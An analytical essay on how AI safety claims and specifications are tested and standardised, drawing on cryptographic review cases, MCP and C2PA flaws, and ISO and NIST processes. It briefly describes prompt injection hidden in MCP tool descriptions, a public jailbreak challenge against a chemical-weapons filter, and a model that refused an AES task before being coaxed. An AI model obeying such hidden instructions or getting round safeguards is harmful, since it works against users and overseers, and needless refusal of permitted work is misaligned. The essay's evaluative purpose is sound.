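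Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose one company in a hundred has a serious accident each year and the rule halves that rate. Among 200 companies that follow the rule and 200 that don't, a researcher would expect one accident in the first group and two in the second, a difference that chance alone often produces. Companies have good reasons not to report their accidents, so the researcher might not hear of any.

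Researchers therefore tend to measure something easier. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They found that 81% tested only for known risks and 79% relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished harms by severity. They warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

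Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem using Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. When they multiplied the share of requests it didn't refuse by how often each subject comes up in real conversations, the estimated exposure was about six times higher for hate and toxicity than for self-harm, despite the similar refusal rates. The other two rows of their table seem to contain an error, since the results are correct only if the frequencies for violence and sexual content are swapped.

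NIST, the US standards agency, also notes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, that such tests can't meet every objective of an evaluation. It helps to ask which propositions a test establishes, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends for safety evaluations. A perfect MCP score establishes that the software replied correctly in certain exchanges, which is useful but is not evidence about accidents.

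Nathanson and colleagues came closer to testing usefulness by trying out a bill of materials in practice. They wrote their own, with ten categories of information, and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models while working with their laboratory's internal AI platform. Many entries relied on publisher statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to do at scale. They concluded that a list of components doesn't show how those components might combine to create a weakness. This is one laboratory's experience with its own format, and it led to the framework the team now promotes, but it suggests that completing a form doesn't necessarily make a system safer.

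Adopting shared code can even spread a fault. Sun and colleagues sent malformed website and icon addresses to 32 public MCP servers written in TypeScript, from providers that included Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted them, probably because the shared kit doesn't check them. But of the 21 servers that supported read requests, 15 rejected a malformed address in one, so some developers had probably added their own checks.

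Researchers could test a smaller version of the question by staging the same wrong payment for forty investigators, giving half of them logs that follow the specification and the other half whatever logs the software kept before. They could compare how long each group takes to find the cause and how often it gets the cause right. This would take weeks instead of years. It wouldn't measure accidents, but a log that doesn't help an investigator is unlikely to prevent the next wrong payment.

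## What public review finds and what it misses

Conformance tests find only the faults their writers thought of. Public review brings in outsiders who may think of others, and the best record of how well this works comes from cryptography. For decades, cryptographers have published their designs for others to attack, and when a design fails, anyone can verify the failure.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Large quantum computers would break much of the encryption and many of the digital signatures in use today. In December 2016 NIST therefore asked cryptographers to submit replacements. It published the designs it accepted and invited anyone to attack them. According to *Status Report on the Third Round* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022), NIST received 82 submissions, accepted 69, and narrowed the field in rounds to 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020.

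Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of seven finalists among those 15. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key for one of its versions in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. NIST dropped Rainbow that July.

SIKE, which let two computers agree on a secret key, lasted a few months longer. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) describes an attack that broke a version meant to meet NIST's lowest security level in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Their first program had taken 62 minutes, according to *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post that shared the paper on NIST's public forum the day the paper appeared. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving a smaller SIKE puzzle, and the attack solved it in under five minutes (Sutherland, 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack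 on SIKE SIDH*).

The response was quick. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure and advised people not to use it, according to *Status Report on the Fourth Round* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025). The attackers had published code that anyone could run, so nobody had to argue about how serious the flaw was.

The discovery came late, though. In a talk, Castryck and Decru (2023) dated the underlying design to 2011 and SIKE's promotion to the fourth round to 5 July 2022, only 25 days before their attack. The attack's main ingredient was a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before anyone designed SIKE. Able cryptographers had studied SIKE for years, but few of them knew that area of geometry.

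### How many candidates failed

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted the failures across the whole competition. A candidate counted as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a common cipher whose security NIST had set as the minimum. A candidate could therefore fail this test even if no one could break it in practice.

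Attackers broke 20 of the 69 candidates in the first round and roughly a dozen more over the next five years, bringing the total to 48% by November 2023. According to Bernstein (2023), 25% of the candidates not broken in the first round had been broken by 2023, compared with 36% of those that NIST picked for the second round.

This looks bad for NIST, since its picks did worse than the whole group of survivors. Bernstein had entries in the competition and has persistently criticized how NIST ran it, but anyone can check the count. The result is probably due partly to cryptographers no longer attacking candidates that have already lost. If so, some of the rejected designs look sound only because nobody is trying to break them. Bernstein warns that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

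Readers can't tell from "no known flaws" alone whether fifty experts tried to break a specification or nobody read it.

### HAWK and AI critics

NIST later opened a second competition for signature schemes. In December 2025, Liu asked NIST's forum for attacks on the candidates and for errors in their specifications and proofs (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025). One candidate, HAWK, reached the third round in May 2026, but its designers withdrew it within three months.

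The first serious claim against HAWK was wrong. On 25 June four researchers posted a preprint describing what might be a fast attack. They acknowledged that it depended on four plausible assumptions they had not tested, and they did not claim that HAWK was broken. Saarinen then spent two days building the attack with the help of AI models (*On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). If the preprint was right, doubling the problem size should have multiplied the number of tries by about eight, but the quantity that seemed to govern that number grew about 360-fold. Saarinen published the result on 5 July, and the researchers later acknowledged that one assumption had failed.

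A correct attack on HAWK, which had been through two years of expert review, followed on 28 July. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) cut the estimated number of basic operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108, below the minimum of about 2^143 that NIST had set in its first competition. Straznickas and Weis also recovered a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, in a few hours on one server. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

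HAWK's designers had received the attack privately in June and withdrew the scheme the day after publication. Larger HAWK keys would still have been impractical to break, but restoring the intended security required doubling their size, which removed much of the reason to choose HAWK.

AI makes skilled criticism much easier to get, but people still have to check it. In the same project, Mythos took a week to find a better attack on a weakened form of AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Nobody could run the attack because it needed an impossible amount of data. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because it produced a key.

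Proof-checking software offers another way to settle such questions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two winners of NIST's first competition, along with 132 main statements that a proof-checking program had verified. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that 21 independent cryptographers, several of whom received the results two weeks early, found no practical threat. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions. The proof checker confirms that the theorems hold, but a person still has to read them to see whether they match what the papers say in English.

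The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a comment reposted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world is still choosing its new cryptographic standards. When HAWK was replaced in 2026, its designers lost a candidate, but replacing it after ten years of use would have meant changing the software and hardware in every system that relied on it.

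### TLS 1.3

Earlier versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, went into use before critics examined them. Researchers published the BEAST attack in 2011, Lucky Thirteen in 2013 and Logjam in 2015, and each time browser makers and server operators had to patch or switch off features that millions of people relied on.

The IETF invited attacks on TLS 1.3 before releasing it. Its working group published 28 numbered drafts after the first, from 2014 to 2018, and academics built mathematical models of several of them. In 2016, Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe modelled the tenth draft in a program that searches for ways to defeat a protocol. When they added a proposed feature that let users prove their identity later in a session, the program found a way for an attacker to impersonate a user. The working group changed the design,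 and no user ran the faulty version.

The academics had good reasons to take part. A flaw in a protocol that every browser would soon use makes a strong conference paper, and the editors could still change the text. A year after release, the flaw would have been much harder to fix.

The mathematical models missed at least two problems. In trials, some connections failed because network equipment didn't recognise the new protocol, so the group made it look more like the old one. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack that applies when two machines share one key and either can start the connection, an arrangement the earlier proofs had not covered. A proof applies only under its assumptions, and people who deploy a protocol tend to find arrangements that its designers left out.

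### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to run TLS. A version released in March 2012 had a bug that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Anyone could read the code, but the public didn't learn of the bug until 7 April 2014, about 25 months later, after researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon had found it independently. A team led by Zakir Durumeric estimated that between 24% and 55% of the popular websites using encryption had been vulnerable.

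The specification correctly required software to discard any message whose stated length was too large, but OpenSSL's code didn't check the length. A conformance test that sent one such message would have exposed the bug.

One other developer had reviewed the change before it went in and missed the fault. Most companies that used OpenSSL presumably assumed that somebody else was reading the code. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working full-time. After Heartbleed, large technology companies paid through the Linux Foundation for more developers and an audit.

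The Heartbleed bug could also have occurred in a closed library, where outsiders would have had a harder time finding it, though people often use it as an argument against open code. Publishing the OpenSSL code made review possible, but nobody had the job of reviewing it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating them. It entered an international ISO/IEC standard in 2005 and a NIST standard in June 2006, so it had passed through formal bodies with committees and comment periods.

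Critics found problems early. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen told NIST that the draft's output was not quite random, but NIST published the method anyway. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever had chosen the method's two fixed constants could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable.

Shumow and Ferguson could prove only that a back door was possible. Proving that one existed required the secret number, so they did not accuse anyone. NIST left the method in its standard, and many cryptographers thought the matter unimportant because the method was slow and they expected nobody to use it. But the company RSA Security had made it the default in a toolkit that other companies built into their products.

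In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the method and removed it from its recommendations in 2015. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in an RSA product. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

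Public review worked in 2007, but the standard did not change for six more years. The critics were asking NIST to doubt the NSA, which it relied on for expertise, and no rule required NIST to answer them.

The same agency, NIST, dealt with SIKE and Rainbow within months. It had said before the competition that security would be its main criterion, outsiders had designed the candidates, and NIST had alternatives. Organisations can act on criticism much more easily when they have no stake in the design.

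### Security flaws in the Model Context Protocol

MCP came out in November 2024 without rules on how a remote server should check who is calling it. The project added some in March 2025, the same month OpenAI announced its support for MCP. By then developers had built many servers.

Engineers who specialise in login systems objected to the new rules. Each server was supposed to act as its own login authority, whereas most companies use one central system for all their software. The June 2025 version separated the two roles. It also required clients to state which server an access token was for, to make it harder for a dishonest server to reuse the token elsewhere. The critics knew the subject and could point to existing Internet standards, and the maintainers wanted large companies as users. The correction took about three months.

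Another weakness has been harder to fix. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a server can hide instructions to the AI model inside a tool's description, where users seldom look. Under the specification, developers were already supposed to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they trusted the server, and a person SHOULD be able to refuse a tool call. But a specification can't make a model ignore text that developers distrust. Letting a person refuse is also only a recommendation, and people who approve dozens of calls a day stop reading them.

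Other flaws were in software built around the protocol. In July 2025 the company JFrog reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run commands on a user's computer. It was in a connector that had been downloaded more than 437,000 times. As with Heartbleed, changing the specification would not have fixed it, and the connector's maintainer had to release a new version.

### Problems with C2PA

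The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a specification for labelling where a picture, video or recording came from. A camera or program attaches a digitally signed record of how it made the file. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

Starting in 2023, the image-forensics specialist Neal Krawetz published forged pictures with signed records that some checking tools accepted as valid. The signatures were mathematically correct, but the tools did too little to check that the signer was the one named in the record. The coalition later set up an official list of trusted certificate issuers and a programme for testing products. The fault was easy to demonstrate because people could check the published pictures themselves.

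In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. These steps repaired the system but also removed the credentials from honest photographers' pictures.

A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake image, because the C2PA specification provides a record of origin, not proof that the scene was real. A newspaper reader who sees an official-looking label may not make that distinction.

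### What effective review needs

Four things seem to decide whether public review finds a serious flaw and leads to a repair.

Public review needs critics with the right skills, who may come from outside the field. Finding the flaw in SIKE took a specialist in geometry, and finding the problems in MCP's login rules took people who ran company login systems. The number of reviewers matters less, since a thousand web developers could have read SIKE's specification without finding the flaw.

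Critics also need a reward for finding faults. The reward can be money, as with Microsoft's puzzle, but academics mostly work for publications and reputation. Before Heartbleed, checking the memory handling in somebody else's working code earned very little of either, and few people did it.

For public review to work well, a critic has to be able to show the fault beyond dispute, for example by recovering a key or forging a picture that passes the official check. Nobody had done this for Dual_EC_DRBG, so NIST could easily treat the finding as a theoretical concern. This condition also protects designers from bad criticism. Saarinen could refute the June claim against HAWK because it was precise enough to implement.

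Finally, somebody has to be obliged to respond. People most often overlook this condition when they say a document has been "open to comment". The six-year delay over Dual_EC_DRBG came after critics with the right skills had published their findings.

These conditions come from a few famous cases, so the sample is biased. It also leaves out any flaws that review missed and nobody has found since.

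### AI safety claims

Some AI safety claims meet the conditions quite well and others hardly meet them, depending mainly on what a critic would have to produce.

| Claim | What would show it to be false | Who could show it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our filter stops the model from helping with this kind of harm" | One harmful answer that gets past the filter | Anyone with access, if the company's terms allow the attempt |
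| "The model scored 12% on this test" | The same test giving a clearly different score | Someone with the same model version, questions and settings |
| "The model can't do this dangerous task" | One success, perhaps with better tools or instructions | Skilled testers, often with the safeguards switched off |
| "The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it" | Records of different behaviour in real use | Mostly the company, which holds the records |
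| "Our framework keeps the risk acceptable" | Possibly an accident, though people could still disagree | Nobody, before the accident |

Claims about filters are the most similar to claims in cryptography. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to defeat a system that screened questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. In an earlier trial, none of 183 people found a method that worked on every question, but that version also refused too many harmless requests. A reader who had seen only the earlier result would have overestimated the approach.

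The public exercise had skilled attackers, prize money, and a clear result for each attempt, and the company had committed to paying. Few AI safety claims are tested under these conditions. Many companies' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tries without permission can lose their account. In 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking companies to protect people who test models in good faith.

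Claims that a model can't do something are less reliable, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers were not good enough. On AES, Anthropic's model at first refused to try, saying that improvement was impossible. After a few short messages of encouragement, it found the better attack. An evaluator who stopped at the first answer would have reported that the model lacked the ability.

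Claims about whole frameworks meet the fewest conditions. Suppose a company writes that it will pause a release if its model reaches a "high" level of risk. A critic can object that "high" is vague, that the threshold is too lenient, or that the people who decide will have bonuses that depend on the release. All three objections may be right, but the critic can't prove them the way a recovered key proves that a cipher is broken, so the company can disagree. Using AI to find more objections would not change this, because the critic couldn't prove those either.

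A company can still break its framework into parts that critics can test. For example, it can promise to publish its test results at least seven days before release, with the model version and the instructions it used. Anyone can check whether the company keeps that promise, whereas "We test every model before release" is hard to check from outside. The company can also name a person who must answer every documented criticism within a fixed time, and publish both the criticism and the answer. Without that requirement, someone who finds a real fault in a framework is in much the same position as Shumow and Ferguson in 2007.

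## Turning an open specification into a recognised standard

Even a carefully reviewed open specification is voluntary. It gains authority when many people use it, a law or a buyer names it, auditors certify companies against it, or a formal standards body adopts it. SPDX, a format for software and AI bills of materials, gained authority before a formal standards body adopted it.

### Use, regulation and certification

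Developers have put SPDX's short licence codes into millions of source files, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that works on metadata. The Linux kernel uses them throughout, as do package registries such as npm and PyPI. In October 2025, SPDX announced that the Python Software Foundation had adopted the SPDX format for its bills of materials. No law requires any of this, but a new tool that couldn't read SPDX codes would be of little use to these projects.

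In July 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out the minimum contents of a software bill of materials and listed SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags as acceptable formats. ISO didn't publish SPDX as a standard until six weeks later, and CycloneDX didn't become a formal standard until 2024. Rajbahadur and colleagues add that US medical device rules refer to both. For a supplier who wants to sell to an American hospital, that reference probably matters more than ISO recognition.

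Certification suits specifications about how a company works, because software can't check a company's procedures the way it can check a data file. OpenChain's specification on open-source licence compliance, now ISO/IEC 5230, is an example. A company can declare that it conforms or pay an outside certifier to check, and must reconfirm its conformance within 18 months. If a specification's requirements are weak, a certificate gives little information about the company.

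Formal adoption still has advantages. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status (ISO/IEC, 2026), and governments are expected to base their technical rules on them where they can. Public buyers also find an ISO number easy to put in a contract. But an ISO number doesn't bring the EU's presumption of conformity, which only a cited harmonised standard provides.

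### How ISO and IEC adopt a finished text

ISO and IEC write information technology standards together in a committee called JTC 1. An ordinary standard takes 24 to 36 months, according to *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023). JTC 1 has long had a faster route for "publicly available specifications" (PAS) that another organisation has already finished. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (1999) set a target of eleven months for this route.

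Only a recognised submitter could use this route. Under ISO/IEC JTC 1's older rules, an organisation applied by describing itself and naming the first specifications it planned to submit, and the participating national bodies voted on the application for three months. A volunteer group doesn't need its own recognition if its host organisation already has it. The Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, was recognised in May 2020, and SPDX was its second submission, according to TFiR's *SPDX 2.2 Is The Second ISO/IEC JTC 1 Submission From JDF*.

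The submitter then sent in the whole text, and the national bodies voted on it for 12 weeks. If it passed, about eight weeks of processing and translation followed, as ToIP's *Summary JTC1 PAS process within ISO* describes. A draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026), so if 20 vote, six can block it. Abstentions don't count, and neither does a "no" without a technical comment.

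The voters can reject the text but can do little to improve it. In 2023 the standards consortium OASIS was preparing to submit a specification for security advisories. It told the group that wrote it that OASIS would fix small errors but not accept substantive technical changes, because the work was already approved. The official ballot would also go to the whole of JTC 1 instead of its cybersecurity experts, so OASIS planned to show those experts a draft beforehand. An ISO number on an adopted specification therefore means that enough countries accepted it, not that an ISO committee worked through it clause by clause.

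On 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC replaced the PAS route and an older fast-track procedure with a single "adoption process" (ISO, 2026). The outside text must now fill a recognised gap in a committee's work. After a successful vote, the committee's chair and secretariat consult the head office and decide how to handle technical comments. Comments that can wait are kept for the next revision, and the text goes straight to publication. If the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends unless the submitter agreed in advance to continue through the ordinary process.

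A chair who finds a real but modest mistake must therefore choose between stopping the adoption and publishing the mistake. Most will probably be tempted to publish. The new rules also shorten the ordinary route, at least on paper, because ISO cancels projects that don't reach approval within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

### SPDX's two submissions

SPDX has used the PAS route twice, both times under the old rules.

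| | SPDX 2.2.1 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text ready or nearly ready to submit | August 2020 | November 2025 |
| Vote opened | 8 December 2020 | 16 March 2026 |
| Vote closed | 2 March 2021 | 8 June 2026 |
| ISO published the standard | 24 August 2021 | Not announced by 12 October 2026 |

The SPDX team was too optimistic about timing the first time it sought an ISO standard. In June 2020 it thought ISO might need up to a year (SPDX, *Technical Team/Minutes/2020-06-23*, 2020), and by August it expected a standard in four or five months (SPDX, *General Meeting/Minutes/2020-08-06*, 2020). The standard took more than twelve months. The text waited about four months for its vote, and ISO published the standard 25 weeks after the vote closed, instead of the eight weeks in the official outline.

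Most of the delay in standardising SPDX 3.0 came before ISO had the text. SPDX released the version in April 2024 and was still preparing the submission in the autumn of 2025, which involved answering a reviewer's points, producing a Word document and correcting it by hand. At the end of October, SPDX's technical team expected to finish within days, but the vote didn't open until March.

ISO lists the vote as closed, but SPDX had not announced an approval in its *News & Announcements* by 12 October 2026. That isn't a bad sign, because at the pace of the first submission ISO would publish version 3.0 around the end of November.

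### The open version moves on

SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate of version 3.1 on 26 January, seven weeks before the vote on 3.0 opened, so the national bodies were voting on a text that SPDX had already started to replace. Version 3.1 adds safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations.

The AI parts are changing too. In November 2025 the technical team planned to add AI agents and prompts in version 3.1, and probably leave retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, for 3.2. It was also discussing a seven-level scale of automation, from "not automated" to "autonomous". The ISO text still has the three-answer autonomy field that confused readers in 2024.

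Another planned addition would let a supplier mark information as a "known unknown" or as redacted. The team wanted this because of the minimum contents that the US cybersecurity agency CISA expects. Participants at an OpenChain (2025) meeting had complained that such gaps are hard to express in SPDX. The addition would partly solve the problem of blank fields, but the version at ISO doesn't include it.

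The only ISO edition currently in force, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, has no AI fields, so a supplier can truthfully claim to follow it without documenting anything about its models. Once ISO publishes version 3.0, a buyer can ask for that edition, but a buyer who needs records of AI agents will also have to name the open version 3.1.

Even small changes take a long time once a specification has an ISO edition. On 25 June 2025 OpenChain's steering committee approved an update that mainly shortened the period for confirming conformance from 18 months to 12. The committee expected to release it around the second quarter of 2026, partly because ISO first had to finish a periodic review of the existing standard. The ISO edition would then need its own ballot.

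The web standards body W3C avoids this problem by being selective. According to its *Selection Process*, it submits only specifications of the highest stability, with no deployment problems and a clear need for formal status. Few specifications for AI agents would qualify today.

### CycloneDX and Ecma

CycloneDX, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, does much the same job as SPDX. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, developers tend to choose SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for tracking vulnerabilities. CycloneDX added support for describing machine-learning models in June 2023, ten months before SPDX released its AI fields.

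OWASP took CycloneDX to Ecma International, which standardises JavaScript, instead of ISO. Ecma's standards are voted on by its members, mostly technology companies, rather than by national bodies as at ISO. OWASP released CycloneDX 1.6 in April 2024, the same month SPDX 3.0 came out, and Ecma published CycloneDX 1.6 as ECMA-424 that June. ISO could hardly have published SPDX 3.0 as quickly, even if SPDX had submitted it at once.

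This faster process gives fewer parties a vote. No country's standards body had to approve ECMA-424, and there was no national enquiry in which a consumer group or a hospital could comment. The loss is modest for a data format, because programmers will find its errors quickly, but it would matter much more for rules on acceptable risk.

An Ecma standard can go on to ISO later. Participants in the OpenChain meeting expected this for Package URL, a way of naming software packages that both formats use, and estimated that the ISO stage would take about nine months. The SPDX text that went to the vote includes version 1 of Package URL as a compulsory annex. If the Ecma text differs from that annex, developers will have two official definitions of Package URL.

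### Price, copyright and control

OMG, another standards consortium, published its edition, *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX)* (2025), under the Community Specification License, which lets others reuse the text. The copy of version 3.0 that went to the ISO vote has an ISO copyright notice with all rights reserved. ISO sells it for 135 Swiss francs, and DIN sells the ISO draft from 154.60 euros, although the substance is still free on SPDX's website.

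A finished standard can still be free. For example, IEC (2021) directs readers to a site where they can download ISO/IEC 5962:2021. Free access is unusual for an ISO standard, so a group that cares about it should ask before submitting a specification.

Under the new rules, ISO and IEC publish the adopted edition under their own copyright, while the originating organisation keeps the copyright in its original. The community can therefore keep editing its own version, but it doesn't automatically control the adopted one, which either an ISO or IEC committee or the submitter may maintain. If a committee maintains it, the two texts can diverge. If the submitter does, it has to repeat the whole adoption process for each revision it proposes. SPDX has kept control of its text by resubmitting, and the main drawback has been the time this takes.

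### NIST's zero drafts

Groups such as SPDX write a specification for their own use and take it to a standards body later. NIST is piloting a process in which the draft is meant for a standards body from the start. It announced the pilot in March 2025, after people in the field had repeatedly said that AI standards were needed quickly and required a much wider range of expertise than standards committees usually have. Meeting one of these needs tends to make the other harder to meet.

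For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft, revises it and submits the result, which it calls a "zero draft", to a standards body as a proposal for new work. People can comment by email or at listening sessions hosted by other organisations. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* also lists NIST's AI consortium and a working group on coordinating AI standards as sources of comments. NIST offered four topics and chose two: public documentation of datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. It left out terminology and the risks of synthetic content.

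The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, came out in July 2026, 16 months after the announcement. It lists what developers should or could publish about a dataset or model. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) adds that the draft gives advice on common trade-offs and could help organisations too small to design their own templates. The evaluation topic had only an outline at that point.

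Comments on the documentation draft were due by 16 September 2026. NIST planned to use them to revise the draft, possibly for the last time, before submitting it to a standards body, and said that later comments might still inform its work with that body. It had not named the body when it opened the consultation.

The pilot targets the right part of the process, since most of the work on EN 18286, the European quality management standard, came before the public enquiry. So far, though, it does not look likely to save much time. NIST spent 16 months on its text, so if a committee then took the usual 24 to 36 months, the whole process would take at least 40 to 52 months, which is hardly faster than the 41 months for EN 18286. NIST will save time only if its text shortens the committee's work by more than 16 months. The agency expects the drafts to change in committee, and experts who did not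 help write a text often want to reopen it.

Wider participation is a more likely benefit. A charity that could never attend two years of committee meetings can email comments on a public draft. NIST puts comments on the public record, but its call for input doesn't commit it to answering each one. NIST alone decides what goes into the text. Critics it ignores can raise the point again at the standards body if they can get a seat there.

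### The Appia Foundation

Formal standards often set goals for a company without specifying what an auditor should check. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to fill this gap. Appia plans to write free, open specifications that turn standards such as those from ISO and IEC into criteria an assessor can use. One layer will contain requirements and guidance, and another will support the assessment. A white paper released at the launch explains the plan, but the specifications had not yet been written.

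The most ambitious part of the plan is the reuse of evidence. Suppose a bank buys software that assesses loan applications using another company's language model. Under Appia's scheme, the model's developer would show that the model meets the relevant modules, and the bank would rely on that evidence and assess only its own part. At present, the bank and hundreds of other customers might each send the developer a long questionnaire.

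Reuse works well for facts that stay true when the software passes from one company to another, such as who trained the model and which tests it passed, but less well for behaviour. A model that treats applicants fairly in its developer's tests may not do so after the software company has fine-tuned it and given it new instructions. Appia's modules will need to specify which changes invalidate the old evidence, or the bank will be relying on tests of a different version of the model.

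Appia has 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Its director, Craig Shank, said that people whose loans, jobs and schools depend on AI deserve systems that someone has assessed properly. None of the initial members represents those people. Some members have a commercial interest in assessments, including Nemko, which sells testing and certification. Their involvement is not improper, since they know the work, but their interest makes it more important that outsiders can comment on the criteria and get an answer.

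Appia could gain authority in two ways. Its host, the Joint Development Foundation, won recognition under the PAS route and could submit Appia's texts to ISO and IEC. Insurers may give Appia authority sooner. The head of Armilla AI, a member that insures AI risks, said shared criteria would help underwriters price those risks. If insurers charged less for systems that meet Appia's criteria, companies would have a reason to follow them even without a legal requirement or ISO approval.

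### Several specifications for the same job

A developer documenting a model can already choose between SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards, and NIST's templates may soon be a fourth option. NIST says it adjusted its topics to minimise overlap with existing standards projects, and its templates are written for the public, whereas SPDX and CycloneDX are mainly meant to be read by programs. Even so, a small company may have to describe the same training data in three formats for three customers.

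Competition has some benefits, since OWASP and SPDX can each see what the other's users like, and a mistake in one format doesn't affect everyone. Software can also handle some of the extra work of having two formats. For instance, lynkctl, one of the tools SPDX listed in October 2026, writes both. But translation is reliable only where a field has the same meaning in both formats. For example, a program can't turn a yes-or-no answer on autonomy into one of seven levels without guessing.

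Duplication also favours large companies. OpenAI lists eight standards groups and industry forums that it takes part in, besides Appia. A firm with ten employees can perhaps follow one of them, and has to guess which one its customers will care about.

AI security has the same problem, and eight groups that write guidance on it have agreed to coordinate through MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), which they set up in Washington on 21 April 2026. The founders include NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the SANS Institute and two separate OWASP projects, which suggests how much their work overlaps. Rob van der Veer, who founded one of the OWASP projects, led the invitation-only meeting. Membership is now open.

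The founders agreed to share a public repository, to prefer light coordination over new committees and to remain fully independent. These terms probably made it possible to get eight groups to agree in an afternoon, but they also prevent MOSAIC from making a member withdraw a document that duplicates another's. Each group has volunteers, sponsors and its reputation invested in its guidance, so none is likely to be the first to withdraw a document. MOSAIC can still help its members use the same word for the same attack or find a subject that nobody covers, and both would be useful to a security team comparing three checklists.

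## What peer review adds to a preprint

An ISO number indicates that enough countries approved a document. The research behind AI safety specifications seldom has a comparable mark, because much of it appears as preprints, and some of those never reach a journal or conference. Peer review doesn't guarantee that a paper is reliable, and a paper can be reliable without it, though readers tend to assume otherwise. Researchers have measured what reviewers and other readers do with a paper, but mostly in medicine and biology.

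### What arXiv turns away

Moderators at arXiv check a submission's form and subject, but not its proofs or data. New authors also need an endorsement. Until January 2026, a university email address was usually enough. A newcomer now also needs an earlier arXiv paper in the field, or else an established author who will vouch for them. That author doesn't have to check that the work is correct.

A bigger change for AI safety came on 31 October 2025, when arXiv's computer science section tightened its rules for review articles, which survey other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view. Authors must now show that a journal or conference has already peer-reviewed and accepted such a paper, and workshop review generally doesn't count. arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, that most were little more than annotated lists of references, and that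 AI writing tools had made them quick to produce.

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required position papers to pass peer review before submission, and many safety frameworks are position papers. But a framework posted there after that date has not necessarily passed peer review, because moderators decide which papers the rule covers, and a framework that comes with an experiment or some software may be treated as ordinary research. A framework that arXiv refuses can still go on its author's website.

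arXiv has also started to punish carelessness. Thomas Dietterich, a senior computer science moderator there, said in 2026 that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained clear proof that nobody had checked an AI model's output, such as invented references. This removes some of the worst papers. It does nothing about a paper whose references are real and whose experiment is badly designed.

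### Preprints and their published versions

If reviewers often fixed serious faults, published papers would often differ from their preprints. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Inclusive Systematic Reviews*, argue for including preprints in medical evidence reviews, relying on an earlier study of medRxiv, a preprint server for health research. In that study, 77% of preprints reached a journal within 24 months, and over 80% of those were consistent with the journal version.

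The original study, by Janda and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2022), compared 547 clinical preprints with their journal versions. The main outcome measured was the same in 98% of pairs and the sample size in 86%. The numerical results matched in only 81%, but the interpretation matched in 96%.

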